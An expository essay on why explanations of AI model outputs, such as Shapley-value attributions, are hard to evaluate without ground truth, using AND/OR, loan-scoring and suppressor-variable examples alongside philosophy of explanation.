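# Evaluating explanations of AI models when no correct answer is known

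## Explanations of a model's output and the missing correct answer

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of models understandable to people. A model, in this field, is a function that takes a set of variables (the words of a review, the pixels of a photograph, the entries in a patient's record) and returns an output, usually a number such as the probability that the patient has flu. The formula for a large neural network may contain billions of terms, so nobody can find the reason for an output by reading it. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain one output at a time. Checking such an explanation is much harder than checking the output itself, and more data would not remove the difficulty.

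### The forms an explanation takes

The most common form of explanation is an attribution, a list of numbers that is supposed to give each input variable's contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates it with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache get positive weights, and the absence of fatigue counts against the prediction. For an image, software usually draws the numbers as a heat map over the pixels.

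A rationale is a coarser explanation: a set of input variables offered as the reason for an output, without numbers. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven language datasets in which annotators had marked the text supporting each label, such as the phrases that make a film review negative.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the same application would have been approved with a higher income. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses such explanations as a way for people to understand automated decisions, contest them, or get a different result next time.

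A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a given behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit for how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The circuit contains 26 attention heads (components that carry information between word positions), which they sorted into 7 classes. According to the summary in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), some of these heads supply the right name and others suppress the wrong one.

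Most work on evaluation concerns attributions, and four methods of computing them are common. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each variable, which is the rate at which the output changes when that variable changes very slightly. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes random parts of the input, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), reveals the variables' values one at a time and averages the change each one makes to the model's expected output over all possible orders. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient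 along the straight line from a reference input to the actual one and multiplies it by the change in each variable.

Nearly every attribution compares the input with a reference input, called the baseline, either explicitly or implicitly (SHAP uses a whole set of inputs). Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by arguing that people assign blame the same way, comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For photographs they suggest an all-black image. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use all zeros for handwritten digits and the average letter frequencies for DNA sequences. Users have to choose the baseline themselves, and Shrikumar and colleagues advise them to ask what they want to measure differences against.

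### A worked example: AND and OR

The functions AND and OR each take two variables that are either 0 or 1. AND returns 1 only if both variables are 1, while OR returns 1 if at least one of them is. Both functions return 0 at the baseline (0,0) and 1 at the input (1,1). To explain the output at (1,1), we need to determine how much each variable contributed to this change.

One way to measure a variable's contribution is to remove it, by resetting it to its baseline value, and see how much the output drops. For AND, removing either variable lowers the output by 1, since f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 0 = 1. Another way is to start from the baseline and add one variable alone. For AND, this doesn't change the output, since f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 0 − 0 = 0. For OR, the results are reversed. Removing either variable doesn't change the output, because the other keeps it at 1, and adding either one alone raises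 the output by 1.

The Shapley value combines these comparisons. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To compute it, we switch the variables from baseline to actual value one at a time, record how much each switch changes the output, and average each variable's changes over all orders. With AND, the first switch changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each variable goes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. With OR, the first switch raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each variable gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

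| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Cost of removing one variable from (1,1) | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from adding one variable to (0,0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each variable | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For d variables the general formula, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) give it in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

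where the sum runs over every set S of variables that leaves out variable i. In the simplest version v(S) is the model's output when the variables in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two variables both shares equal 1/2, which makes the Shapley value the plain average of the gain from adding and the cost of removing. This is also why the Shapley values at (1,1) cannot tell a reader whether the function is AND or OR.

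All the numbers in the table are correctly calculated from a function with four possible inputs. The first row gives the output for every input, so no further observation could show that one row is "the" contribution. The rows have different uses. A maintenance engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails needs the removal cost. Someone splitting a payment needs shares that add up to the total. The Shapley values do (1/2 + 1/2 = 1), while the removal costs add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR. But that requirement comes from the person splitting the payment, and other shares, such as (1, 0), would also meet it.

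Researchers disagree about whether these zeros are correct. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network that behaves like OR. At (1,1), removing either variable leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient for each is also zero. They count this as a failure of both methods, because the variables plainly matter. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines the true contribution of a part of the input as the drop in output when that part is removed. By that definition, zero is the right answer for both variables of OR, and a method that returned 1/2 for each would score lower. The two groups agree about what the function does but define "contribution" differently.

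Changing the baseline also changes the attributions. Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁·x₂, which equals AND on zeros and ones, at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give (1/2, 1/2). With baseline (1, 0), the first variable does not change, and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1). Both attributions are valid, for different comparisons. Even with the same baseline, the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, take the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the whole change of 1, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. They wrote that a preference for either result "seems somewhat subjective", even though one of the methods was their own.

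### Predictions have labels, explanations do not

A model's predictions, unlike explanations of its output, can be scored against known answers. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise pink fusarium, a fungal infection, in photographs of barley grains. Grain experts had labelled every photograph as infected or not, and the network's answer matched theirs on 96.23% of 6,276 test images. One can dispute individual labels, but whether a grain is infected is a matter of fact.

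Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, formally contrast prediction error with explanation error. The prediction error is the distance between the model's output and the label. An explanation error would be the distance between the explanation and the ground truth, an independently known correct explanation, but for neural networks this ground truth is generally missing. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) had already reviewed ways to cope with this problem, and in November 2026 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still treated the assessment of explanations of language models as an open problem.

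An explanation of a model's output is meant to identify the features that influenced that output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish these from the features that determine the label in the world, and the two sets can be completely different. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to answer "wolf" whenever it found snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture. An explanation that highlights the snow is correct about this classifier, even though snow does not make an animal a wolf. Knowing how wolves differ from huskies therefore does not provide the correct answer needed to check the explanation.

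Complete knowledge of a network is not enough to determine the correct explanation of its output, although a footnote by Hedström and colleagues suggests that it would be. The footnote says that true explanation labels require perfect knowledge of the model. We have that knowledge for AND and OR, and three candidate answers remain. Anyone with a network's weights can compute its output for any input, and therefore the drop in output from removing an input, the gain from adding one, the Shapley value and any other defined quantity, but the weights don't determine which of these quantities is the correct explanation.

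The weights don't contain a fact about contributions that the outputs leave out, either. One network can compute AND as x₁ + x₂ − 1, with negative results replaced by zero, and another as x₁ minus the positive part of x₁ − x₂. The second treats the two variables differently internally, but both networks give the same outputs when the inputs are zeros and ones. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, because credit for an output does not depend on how the network is built. A reader who rejects that principle and wants the internal difference to count has to choose a rule for turning weights into contributions.

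Knowing the model settles some cases. If the output never depends on a variable, then the change in output from removing it, the change from adding it and its Shapley value are all zero, and an explanation that gives it a large share of the credit is wrong under all three definitions. If the model adds up separate effects, the order of switching doesn't matter and the three quantities are equal for a given baseline. They can differ when the effect of one variable depends on another. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observe that methods that present heat maps as explanations assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. That assumption fails even for functions as simple as AND and OR.

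Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, proposes first defining the explanation as a statistical quantity, such as the expected change in the model's output when a given variable is perturbed, and then asking whether a method estimates it well. An explanation is then wrong if it is not close enough to the true value of that quantity, which can be judged without consulting human opinion. This approach reveals numerical errors in computing Shapley values. But Ghidini also writes that the possible definitions are endless. Each sets its own correct answer, and a method can perfectly estimate a quantity that is of no use to the person reading the explanation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two differing attributions is correct is "usually ill-posed", since it amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

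### Faithfulness and plausibility

The faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it represents what the model does. Its plausibility is how convincing it looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. The two are easy to confuse, especially when there is nothing to check the explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for separating them, using the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case, presumably worse than an explanation that looks like nonsense, which at least puts the judge on guard.

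Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The example is contrived, but it shows that an explanation can be useful without being at all faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, on the ground that persuasion is a goal of the explainer rather than a property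 of the explanation.

The AND example also complicates the definition of faithfulness. The statement "each variable contributed 1" is true if it means that removing either variable lowers the output by 1, but false if it means that each supplied 1 of a total of 1. Numbers can therefore be judged faithful only together with a definition of what they mean, and a heat map without one is neither faithful nor unfaithful, however good it looks.

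### Three substitutes for the correct answer

When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers commonly use human annotation as a substitute. Experts or crowd workers mark the part of the input that matters, and an explanation scores well if it matches. This assumes that the model uses the same evidence as people. DeYoung and colleagues count a predicted snippet as a match if the words it shares with a marked snippet make up more than half of all the words in the two. Their annotators agreed with each other well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ran from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where they measured it), but this agreement does not show what the model uses. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that a match with human rationales shows plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on those words. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020)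 also warns that human-marked text may not be what a model needs to reach its prediction.

Even deciding what to mark can be hard. Tětková and colleagues found that an infected kernel often looks unhealthy all over, which would make the whole grain the explanation. If a grain has lost part of its skin, an annotator could mark either the bare patch or its edge. They kept only images where the annotation was obvious, and ended up with 173 for fusarium and 145 for skinned grains, all marked by one annotator. Object outlines in ordinary photographs have the same weakness. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that a model may recognise a bird partly by its background. Comparing an accurate heat map with an outline of the bird then penalises the heat map. Ghidini describes a circular problem in which people reject surprising explanations as wrong, even though an explanation should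 reveal when a model works in an unexpected way.

Lundberg and Lee tried a better version of the idea, with people who knew the model completely. Thirty participants learned of a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. They then divided the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Their answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with competing methods. Each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, the average of +5 when it is added first and −3 when it is added second. Removing either symptom, however, raises the score by 3, so each has a removal effect of −3, opposite in sign to its Shapley value. The participants were told to divide credit for the output between the symptoms, which steers people towards splitting the 2 points evenly. The result is therefore weak evidence that SHAP describes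 the model correctly, though it is decent evidence about how people share credit.

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a simple model, using the model's coefficients, or the variables it uses, as the correct answer. This assumes that these are the true contributions and that a method that recovers them will do as well on a complicated model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most 10 words for any review, took those words as the "gold set", and found that LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME can find which words these models used. It is weaker evidence about the size of each word's contribution, because a coefficient is in general a different quantity, and it is no direct evidence about networks with millions of interacting parts. Logistic regression is also close to the linear form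 that LIME fits, which makes the test easier.

The last substitute is another explanation method, and a new method passes if it agrees with an established one. This assumes that the established method is right, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for assuming this about LIME. Two methods can also agree because they share a flaw. On the OR-like network of Shrikumar and colleagues, for example, gradients and removal both wrongly assign zero importance to each variable.

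### The challenge of unverifiability

Without a borrowed label, researchers use proxy scores, measurable quantities that replace the comparison with ground truth. Many are computed by deleting the variables an explanation ranks highest and recording how far the model's output falls. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that none of the usual families of metrics measures correctness directly and that they can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

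Hedström and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, explained its outputs with three methods, and ranked the methods by two scores meant to measure faithfulness. Plain gradients came first by one score and last by the other. One could choose between the scores by checking which of them ranks good explanations above bad ones, but that requires already knowing which explanations are good, which is what the scores were meant to determine.

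They call this the challenge of unverifiability. A model produces an output, an explanation method uses the model and the output to produce an explanation, and the explanation is then scored. Researchers can check the output against labels, but they have no labels for the explanation. They therefore can't verify the explanation's score either, or any score used to evaluate that score. Sundararajan and colleagues had met the problem in practice six years earlier. No experimental test they could think of let them tell whether a bad result came from the altered inputs, a faulty model or a faulty attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

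A proxy score can still be tested for consistency without a correct explanation, and Hedström and colleagues propose two checks. The score should barely change under small disturbances of the input or weights that leave the prediction unchanged, and it should change clearly under disruptive ones. A score that fails is unreliable, which is useful to know before choosing an explanation method with it. Even if it passes, it may measure the effect of removing a feature when the user wanted each feature's share of a total.

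## How one output can have several correct explanations

The effect of removing a variable and that variable's share of a total are different quantities, so both numbers can be correct for the same output. The general view that one event can have several correct explanations is called explanatory pluralism. Philosophers developed it for shadows, car crashes and human actions, though some of them reject it. Their arguments apply fairly directly to models, and they help with the practical problem of whether two different explanations of an output can both be correct.

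### Explanations as answers to why-questions

*The Scientific Image* (van Fraassen, 1980) describes an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the wording often leaves open which question someone is asking. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why it was Adam who ate it, why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the last question but a poor answer to why he chose an apple over a pear. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. The contrast class can also affect whether there is an answer. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, when her other sons do not, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone at his country club also had untreated syphilis, and the question is why only he developed paresis, nobody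 has an answer.

The questioner also wants a particular kind of reason. Suppose a father asks why the porch light is on, and his son replies that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb. Normally the reply would be cheeky, because the father wants to know whether they are expecting company. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, it answers his question. Van Fraassen therefore writes a why-question as a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the fact to explain, X is the contrast class and R is the relation a fact must bear to P and X to count as a reason.

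Van Fraassen takes another example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician gives the cause of death as haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen points out that these don't add up to one explanation, because the planner takes the brakes as given and asks what would have happened with a clear view, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and asks what would have happened with better brakes. "What the one varies, the other keeps fixed", he writes. The AND function has the same structure. Measuring the loss from removing one variable keeps the other fixed at 1, while measuring the gain from adding it keeps the other fixed at 0.

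Van Fraassen also says that an omniscient being would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but that this information is not itself an explanation, because it doesn't determine which question to answer. Someone who has all the weights of a network is in much the same position.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three things to explain about a system: what it computes and why, the representation and procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It may do so on decimal digits, carrying from right to left, and its parts may be gears or transistors. In *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963), Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, asked four questions about any behaviour: what triggers and controls it, how it develops in the individual, what it does for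 survival, and how it evolved. For example, a gull carries broken eggshells away from its nest. An explanation of what triggers this behaviour is compatible with the finding that shells left nearby help predators find the chicks, because the two answer different questions.

Explanations at different levels still constrain each other. If a cash register prints 10 for 5 + 5, any claim that it adds by a procedure that would give 11 is false. Pluralists can accept this, because they claim only that several explanations may be true together.

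### Kim's argument that explanations exclude each other

Kim (1990), in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, the Spanish version of a 1989 article, defends the principle that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. His concern was human action. We explain why someone climbs a ladder by what the person wants and believes, while a neuroscientist explains the same movements by events in nerves and muscles. If the neural events are sufficient, the climb would have happened whatever the person believed, so the belief seems unnecessary to explain it. According to Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, Kim bases the principle on the views that an explanation is correct only if it corresponds to a real causal relation and that an event has only one sufficient cause at a time.

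The words "complete" and "independent" allow exceptions. If the psychological explanation depends on the neural one in the right way, Kim counts the two as one explanation. He also discusses a fire started by both faulty wiring and lightning, either of which would have been enough. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley, 2000) quotes his judgment that a complete explanation of such an event should mention both causes. Similarly, when both inputs to the OR function are 1, "the output is 1 because x₁ is 1" and "the output is 1 because x₂ is 1" each name a sufficient condition.

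Beakley questions what "complete" means. If a complete cause includes every factor that contributed, there can be only one by definition, and the principle excludes nothing. If it means a sufficient condition, the fire in Kim's own example has two. McIntyre (2002) objects in *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion* that we explain events under a description, and that even a single dependence between two levels can be described in many ways. Someone who accepts only the lowest-level description may lose sight of what needed explaining. Fuhrmann and Mendonça defend Kim in *Causas Excludentes* by distinguishing explanatory relevance from causal relevance. In their view, a belief can be relevant to explaining a movement without being one of its causes. Moore goes further than Kim and argues that a complete physical explanation makes even the explanations that depend on it unnecessary.

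For models, Kim's original principle is less restrictive than it sounds. The weights determine the function, and the function together with a baseline and a definition determines the attribution. An attribution and a circuit for the same output are therefore not independent, so the principle allows both. Moore's version would rule out the attribution, because a list of every multiplication in the network already accounts for the output completely. But that list is useless to almost everyone, which is why people asked for an explanation. Kim's argument does challenge two accounts that each claim to give the whole cause of the same thing. Their supporters need to explain how the two are related, and calling both "valid perspectives" does not explain this.

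### How explanations of a model can differ and all be right

A hypothetical lender uses a model that scores each applicant as income minus twice their debt, both in thousands. The lender refuses applicants who score below 20, approves those who score 45 or more, and sends the rest to a clerk. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 scores 40 − 24 = 16, so the lender refuses the loan.

Everything about this model is known, yet the reason for the refusal depends on which other outcome the applicant asks about. If the applicant asks why the lender refused the loan instead of sending it to a clerk, debt is a sufficient answer, because 2 thousand less of it would have brought the score to the 20 needed for that. Any answer to why the lender didn't approve the loan has to include income, because even without debt the score would have been 40, which is 5 short of approval.

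The baseline can reverse the sign of a contribution:

| | This applicant | Average applicant | Average approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Debt | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Score | 16 | 20 | 54 |
| Contribution of income, by comparison | | −10 | −30 |
| Contribution of debt, by comparison | | +6 | −8 |

The applicant owes less than most applicants but more than most successful ones. Debt therefore raised the score by 6 when the comparison was with all applicants and lowered it by 8 when the comparison was with successful ones. Both statements are true, so a lender could send out whichever one suited it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) mentions this danger where explanation methods disagree, since a company obliged to explain a decision can exploit the disagreement.

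An explanation may also concern one input or all of them. Suppose the lender takes off another 50 points for a recent bankruptcy, which 1 applicant in 1,000 has. This lowers the average score by only 0.05 points, so a report on the model as a whole could reasonably leave it out, even though it is decisive for an applicant who has a recent bankruptcy.

Some questions are about the function a model computes, and others are about the data it was trained on. The wolf classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a picture "wolf" because of the snow in it, and it relied on snow because of its training pictures. The second explanation is about how the model came to rely on snow, which is close to Tinbergen's question about development. Deleting pixels from the picture would not reveal it.

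An explanation in terms of input variables and one in terms of internal parts can likewise both be correct. GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary with "Mary". One explanation is that "John" is repeated in the input, which indicates that the other name comes next. Another is that certain attention heads carry "Mary" to the end of the sentence. If both explanations are accurate, they describe the same computation, as Marr's levels do.

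Finally, explanations serve different purposes. The applicant wants the loan, and paying off 2 thousand would at least get the application to a clerk. But if the applicant borrows that money from a relative and the lender can't see the loan, the score rises without making repayment any more likely. Haufe and colleagues warn that advice that changes a model's output doesn't necessarily change what the model was trained to predict. The advice is therefore correct for someone who wants to pass the lender's check, but wrong for someone who wants to avoid trouble repaying the loan.

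Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, make purpose part of the definition of an explanation. They give five answers to "Why is that car red?", among them that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, that its owner likes red, and that the dealer had no other colour, and they describe a setting that suits each. On their account, a reason is an explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. It need only approximate the truth. This is risky, because an applicant who hears "about 2 thousand less debt" and pays off 1,900 will score 19.8 and be refused again. An approximate explanation should come with a statement of how far off it may be.

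### The suppressor example

The sharpest dispute about attributions arises from the distinction between a function and its data, and concerns suppressor variables. A suppressor is unrelated to the target (the quantity the model predicts) but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. Haufe and colleagues give a minimal example, X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the target and X₂ is independent of it. Y could be the true temperature and X₁ the reading of a faulty thermometer that shows X₂ degrees too little, while a second instrument records the error X₂. The best model adds the two readings, because X₁ + X₂ always equals Y.

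If the temperature is 1 degree and the error is 3, the thermometer reads 1 − 3 = −2 and the model outputs −2 + 3 = 1. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are −2 for the reading and 3 for the error. Because the model only adds, the usual definitions of a contribution all give these numbers. The error gets the larger attribution even though it has nothing to do with the temperature.

A different baseline doesn't help much. If we compare with the average error, X₂ gets zero only on days when the error is average. Taking the correlation between the variables into account, as one version of SHAP does, doesn't help either. That version uses the model's expected output given the variables revealed so far. Suppose that temperature and error both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same spread. The expected output is then 0 before we reveal anything. Revealing a reading of −2 lowers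 it to −1, because on average half of any reading is due to the temperature. Revealing the error then raises it from −1 to 1. In the other order, the error changes nothing and the reading raises the expected output from 0 to 1. The averages over the two orders are (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 for the thermometer and (2 + 0)/2 = 1 for the error, so this version of SHAP attributes the whole output to the suppressor.

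Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for many methods on a related problem with two classes and correlated noise. Most of the methods gave the suppressor non-zero importance, consistent with earlier experiments on generated data. Suppressors also occur outside the laboratory. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that older patients are at greater risk.

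To rule out such misreadings, Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property. A method has this property if a non-zero importance for a variable always implies that the variable, taken by itself, is statistically associated with the target:

variable j gets non-zero importance ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent.

The implication holds in only one direction, so a method may ignore a variable that is associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary but not sufficient for the usual uses of explanations: checking models and data, making scientific discoveries, and finding out what to change in the world. Pattern, which scores each variable of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output, passes on their examples. The thermometer model's output is Y, and the error X₂ is independent of Y, so Pattern gives X₂ a score of zero.

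However, the function X₁ + X₂ does depend on the field labelled X₂. If a clerk types 4 there instead of 3, the output rises from 1 to 2, and an explanation that gave the field no importance would not help the user understand why. Sundararajan and colleagues made this a requirement: if an input and its baseline differ in one variable and have different outputs, that variable must get a non-zero attribution. The input (−2, 3) and the baseline (−2, 0) differ only in X₂ and have outputs 1 and −2, so X₂ must get a non-zero attribution. The statistical association property does not allow this, so no method can satisfy both requirements here.

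The two sides don't conflict, because they are answering different questions. One side asks what happens to the output if only the entry in the field changes, and the output changes by the same amount. The other asks whether X₂ carries information about the temperature, and it carries none. A third question is what happens if the real error grows from 3 to 4 degrees. Then the thermometer reads −3, the model computes −3 + 4, and the output stays at 1. All three answers are true of the same model on the same day. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a variable.

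They are less convincing when they treat their property as a condition that explanations must meet whatever their purpose. In one of their own examples, a developer wants to know which variables a model uses in order to delete the rest. If the developer trusts Pattern and deletes X₂, the model outputs −2 degrees on a day when the temperature is 1 degree. The attribution of 3 was more useful for this purpose. The property also applies to only one variable at a time. Let Y be 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Each coin alone is independent of Y, so a method with the property must give both coins zero, even though together they determine Y completely. Such combinations are among the things scientists hope to discover with explanation methods.

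In medicine or hiring, though, misreading suppressors could do real damage. A hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex because the groups differ, or because doing so cancels a bias in a test score. Haufe and colleagues point out that an attribution looks the same in both cases, and a regulator cannot tell them apart without knowing how the data came about. A physician, by contrast, wants to be sure that a model doesn't rely on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer wants to prune variables. Haufe and colleagues write that no single explanation can serve all three, so in that respect they are pluralists too.

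Haufe and colleagues propose defining the problem before designing the method. Developers should ask users what they need to know, turn the answer into a formal requirement, build a method to meet it, and then test the method by proof and on data for which the right answer is known. Haufe and colleagues complain that developers usually work in the reverse order. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, never say which variables LIME should highlight, so importance ends up meaning whatever the algorithm highlights. As a better model, Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on recourse, the search for the smallest real-world change that would alter a decision. Stating that problem formally allowed Karimi and colleagues to prove that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of the causes at work in the data, which is rarely available. Haufe and colleagues concede that no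 formal check can establish that a definition captures what the user meant, so they rely on agreement among people from different disciplines for that.

### Telling a difference from a conflict

We can use van Fraassen's triple to test whether two explanations conflict. We write out each explanation as a complete claim, stating the model, the input, the baseline or contrast, and the quantity that each number is supposed to equal. If both claims could be true together, the explanations differ without conflicting. Otherwise, at least one is false, and the next step is to find an input or a measurement on which they disagree. Sometimes nobody has said what the numbers mean, so the claims can't be completed and the test can't be applied.

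Applied to pairs of explanations, the test turns up five quite different situations.

The two explanations are often answers to different questions, as the effect of removing an input and its Shapley value are for AND. The reader then only has to choose the one they need.

The question may also be too vague to have one answer. Suppose two analysts are asked for the main reason a loan was refused. One says income, because it accounts for 30 of the 38 points that separate the applicant from a typical approved one. The other says debt, because a small change there would have sent the file to a clerk. Both answers fit the word "main", and someone has to ask the applicant which kind of reason they want, because further study of the model won't settle it.

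In other cases the question is precise, but there is too little evidence to answer it. For example, the two networks from the previous section compute AND by different formulas, and someone who can only submit zeros and ones cannot tell which one is running. A single query with both inputs at one half would show which, because one network returns 0 and the other returns 1/2. Only one of the networks is running, so the two explanations cannot both be correct.

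Explanations can also differ because they describe different models. Leo Breiman observed in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses tell different stories about the same crime. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 variables out of 30 for a linear model, and several of them may come within one per cent of the lowest error. The set of models that predict about equally well is now called the Rashomon set. Each model in it can have a correct explanation that mentions variables the others ignore. These explanations conflict only if someone treats them as claims about the world, such as which variables matter for a disease, rather than claims about their own models. A lender that retrains its model needs new explanations,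 even if hardly any decisions change.

Even when an output has several correct explanations, an explanation can still be wrong. SHAP programs often save time by sampling only some of the orders in which variables can be switched. With the AND function and a single sampled order, x₁ first, the program would return (0, 1). These values correctly describe what each variable added in that order, but reporting them as the Shapley values would be an error, because those are (1/2, 1/2).

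### Where pluralism stops

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that if explanations are answers to questions, and people may ask whatever they like, then any answer can count as an explanation. Their example, which Lloyd and Anderson (1993) discuss in detail in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day of that year. If the relevance relation R can be anything, it can be astral influence, and then the positions of the planets explain the date. Kitcher and Salmon argue that van Fraassen must either accept such explanations or admit that explanatory relevance is objective, which his philosophy of science was meant to avoid.

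Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen had already set a limit. He wrote that nothing can be relevant to an explanation unless it is scientifically relevant, so interests only select among the relations that accepted science recognises, which do not include astral influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* finds the reply plausible as far as it goes, but notes that the theory then relies almost entirely on current science to separate explanations from non-explanations and offers little guidance where scientists disagree about what explains what.

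Explainable AI has the same problem. For example, the attribution (0.9, 0.1) for AND at (1,1) looks arbitrary, but we can produce it by averaging over the two orders and giving 90 per cent of the weight to the order in which x₂ comes first. The arithmetic is correct and the shares add up to 1. We can construct a rule like this for any split of the total, much as we can find a relation between any death and the planets. No accepted theory of models excludes the 90 per cent rule, but it doesn't answer any question that a user has. The limits on acceptable rules therefore have to come from a purpose stated before anyone computes the numbers. This is a stronger reason than the suppressor example for the formal definitions that Haufe and colleagues demand.

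The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims about people's interests. The first, which almost any theory of explanation can accept, is that interests determine what we want explained. The second is that interests determine whether one thing explains another after the question is fully specified. Van Fraassen seems to have held the second as well. In his story of a tower and its shadow, the tower's height explains the shadow's length, but the owner had the tower built that high so that its shadow would reach the terrace, so the shadow also appears to explain the height. Critics answer that the owner's wish, not the shadow, explains the height. Attributions require only the first claim, because once someone has fixed the model, the input, the baseline and the definition, the number follows by calculation and doesn't depend on the reader's interests.

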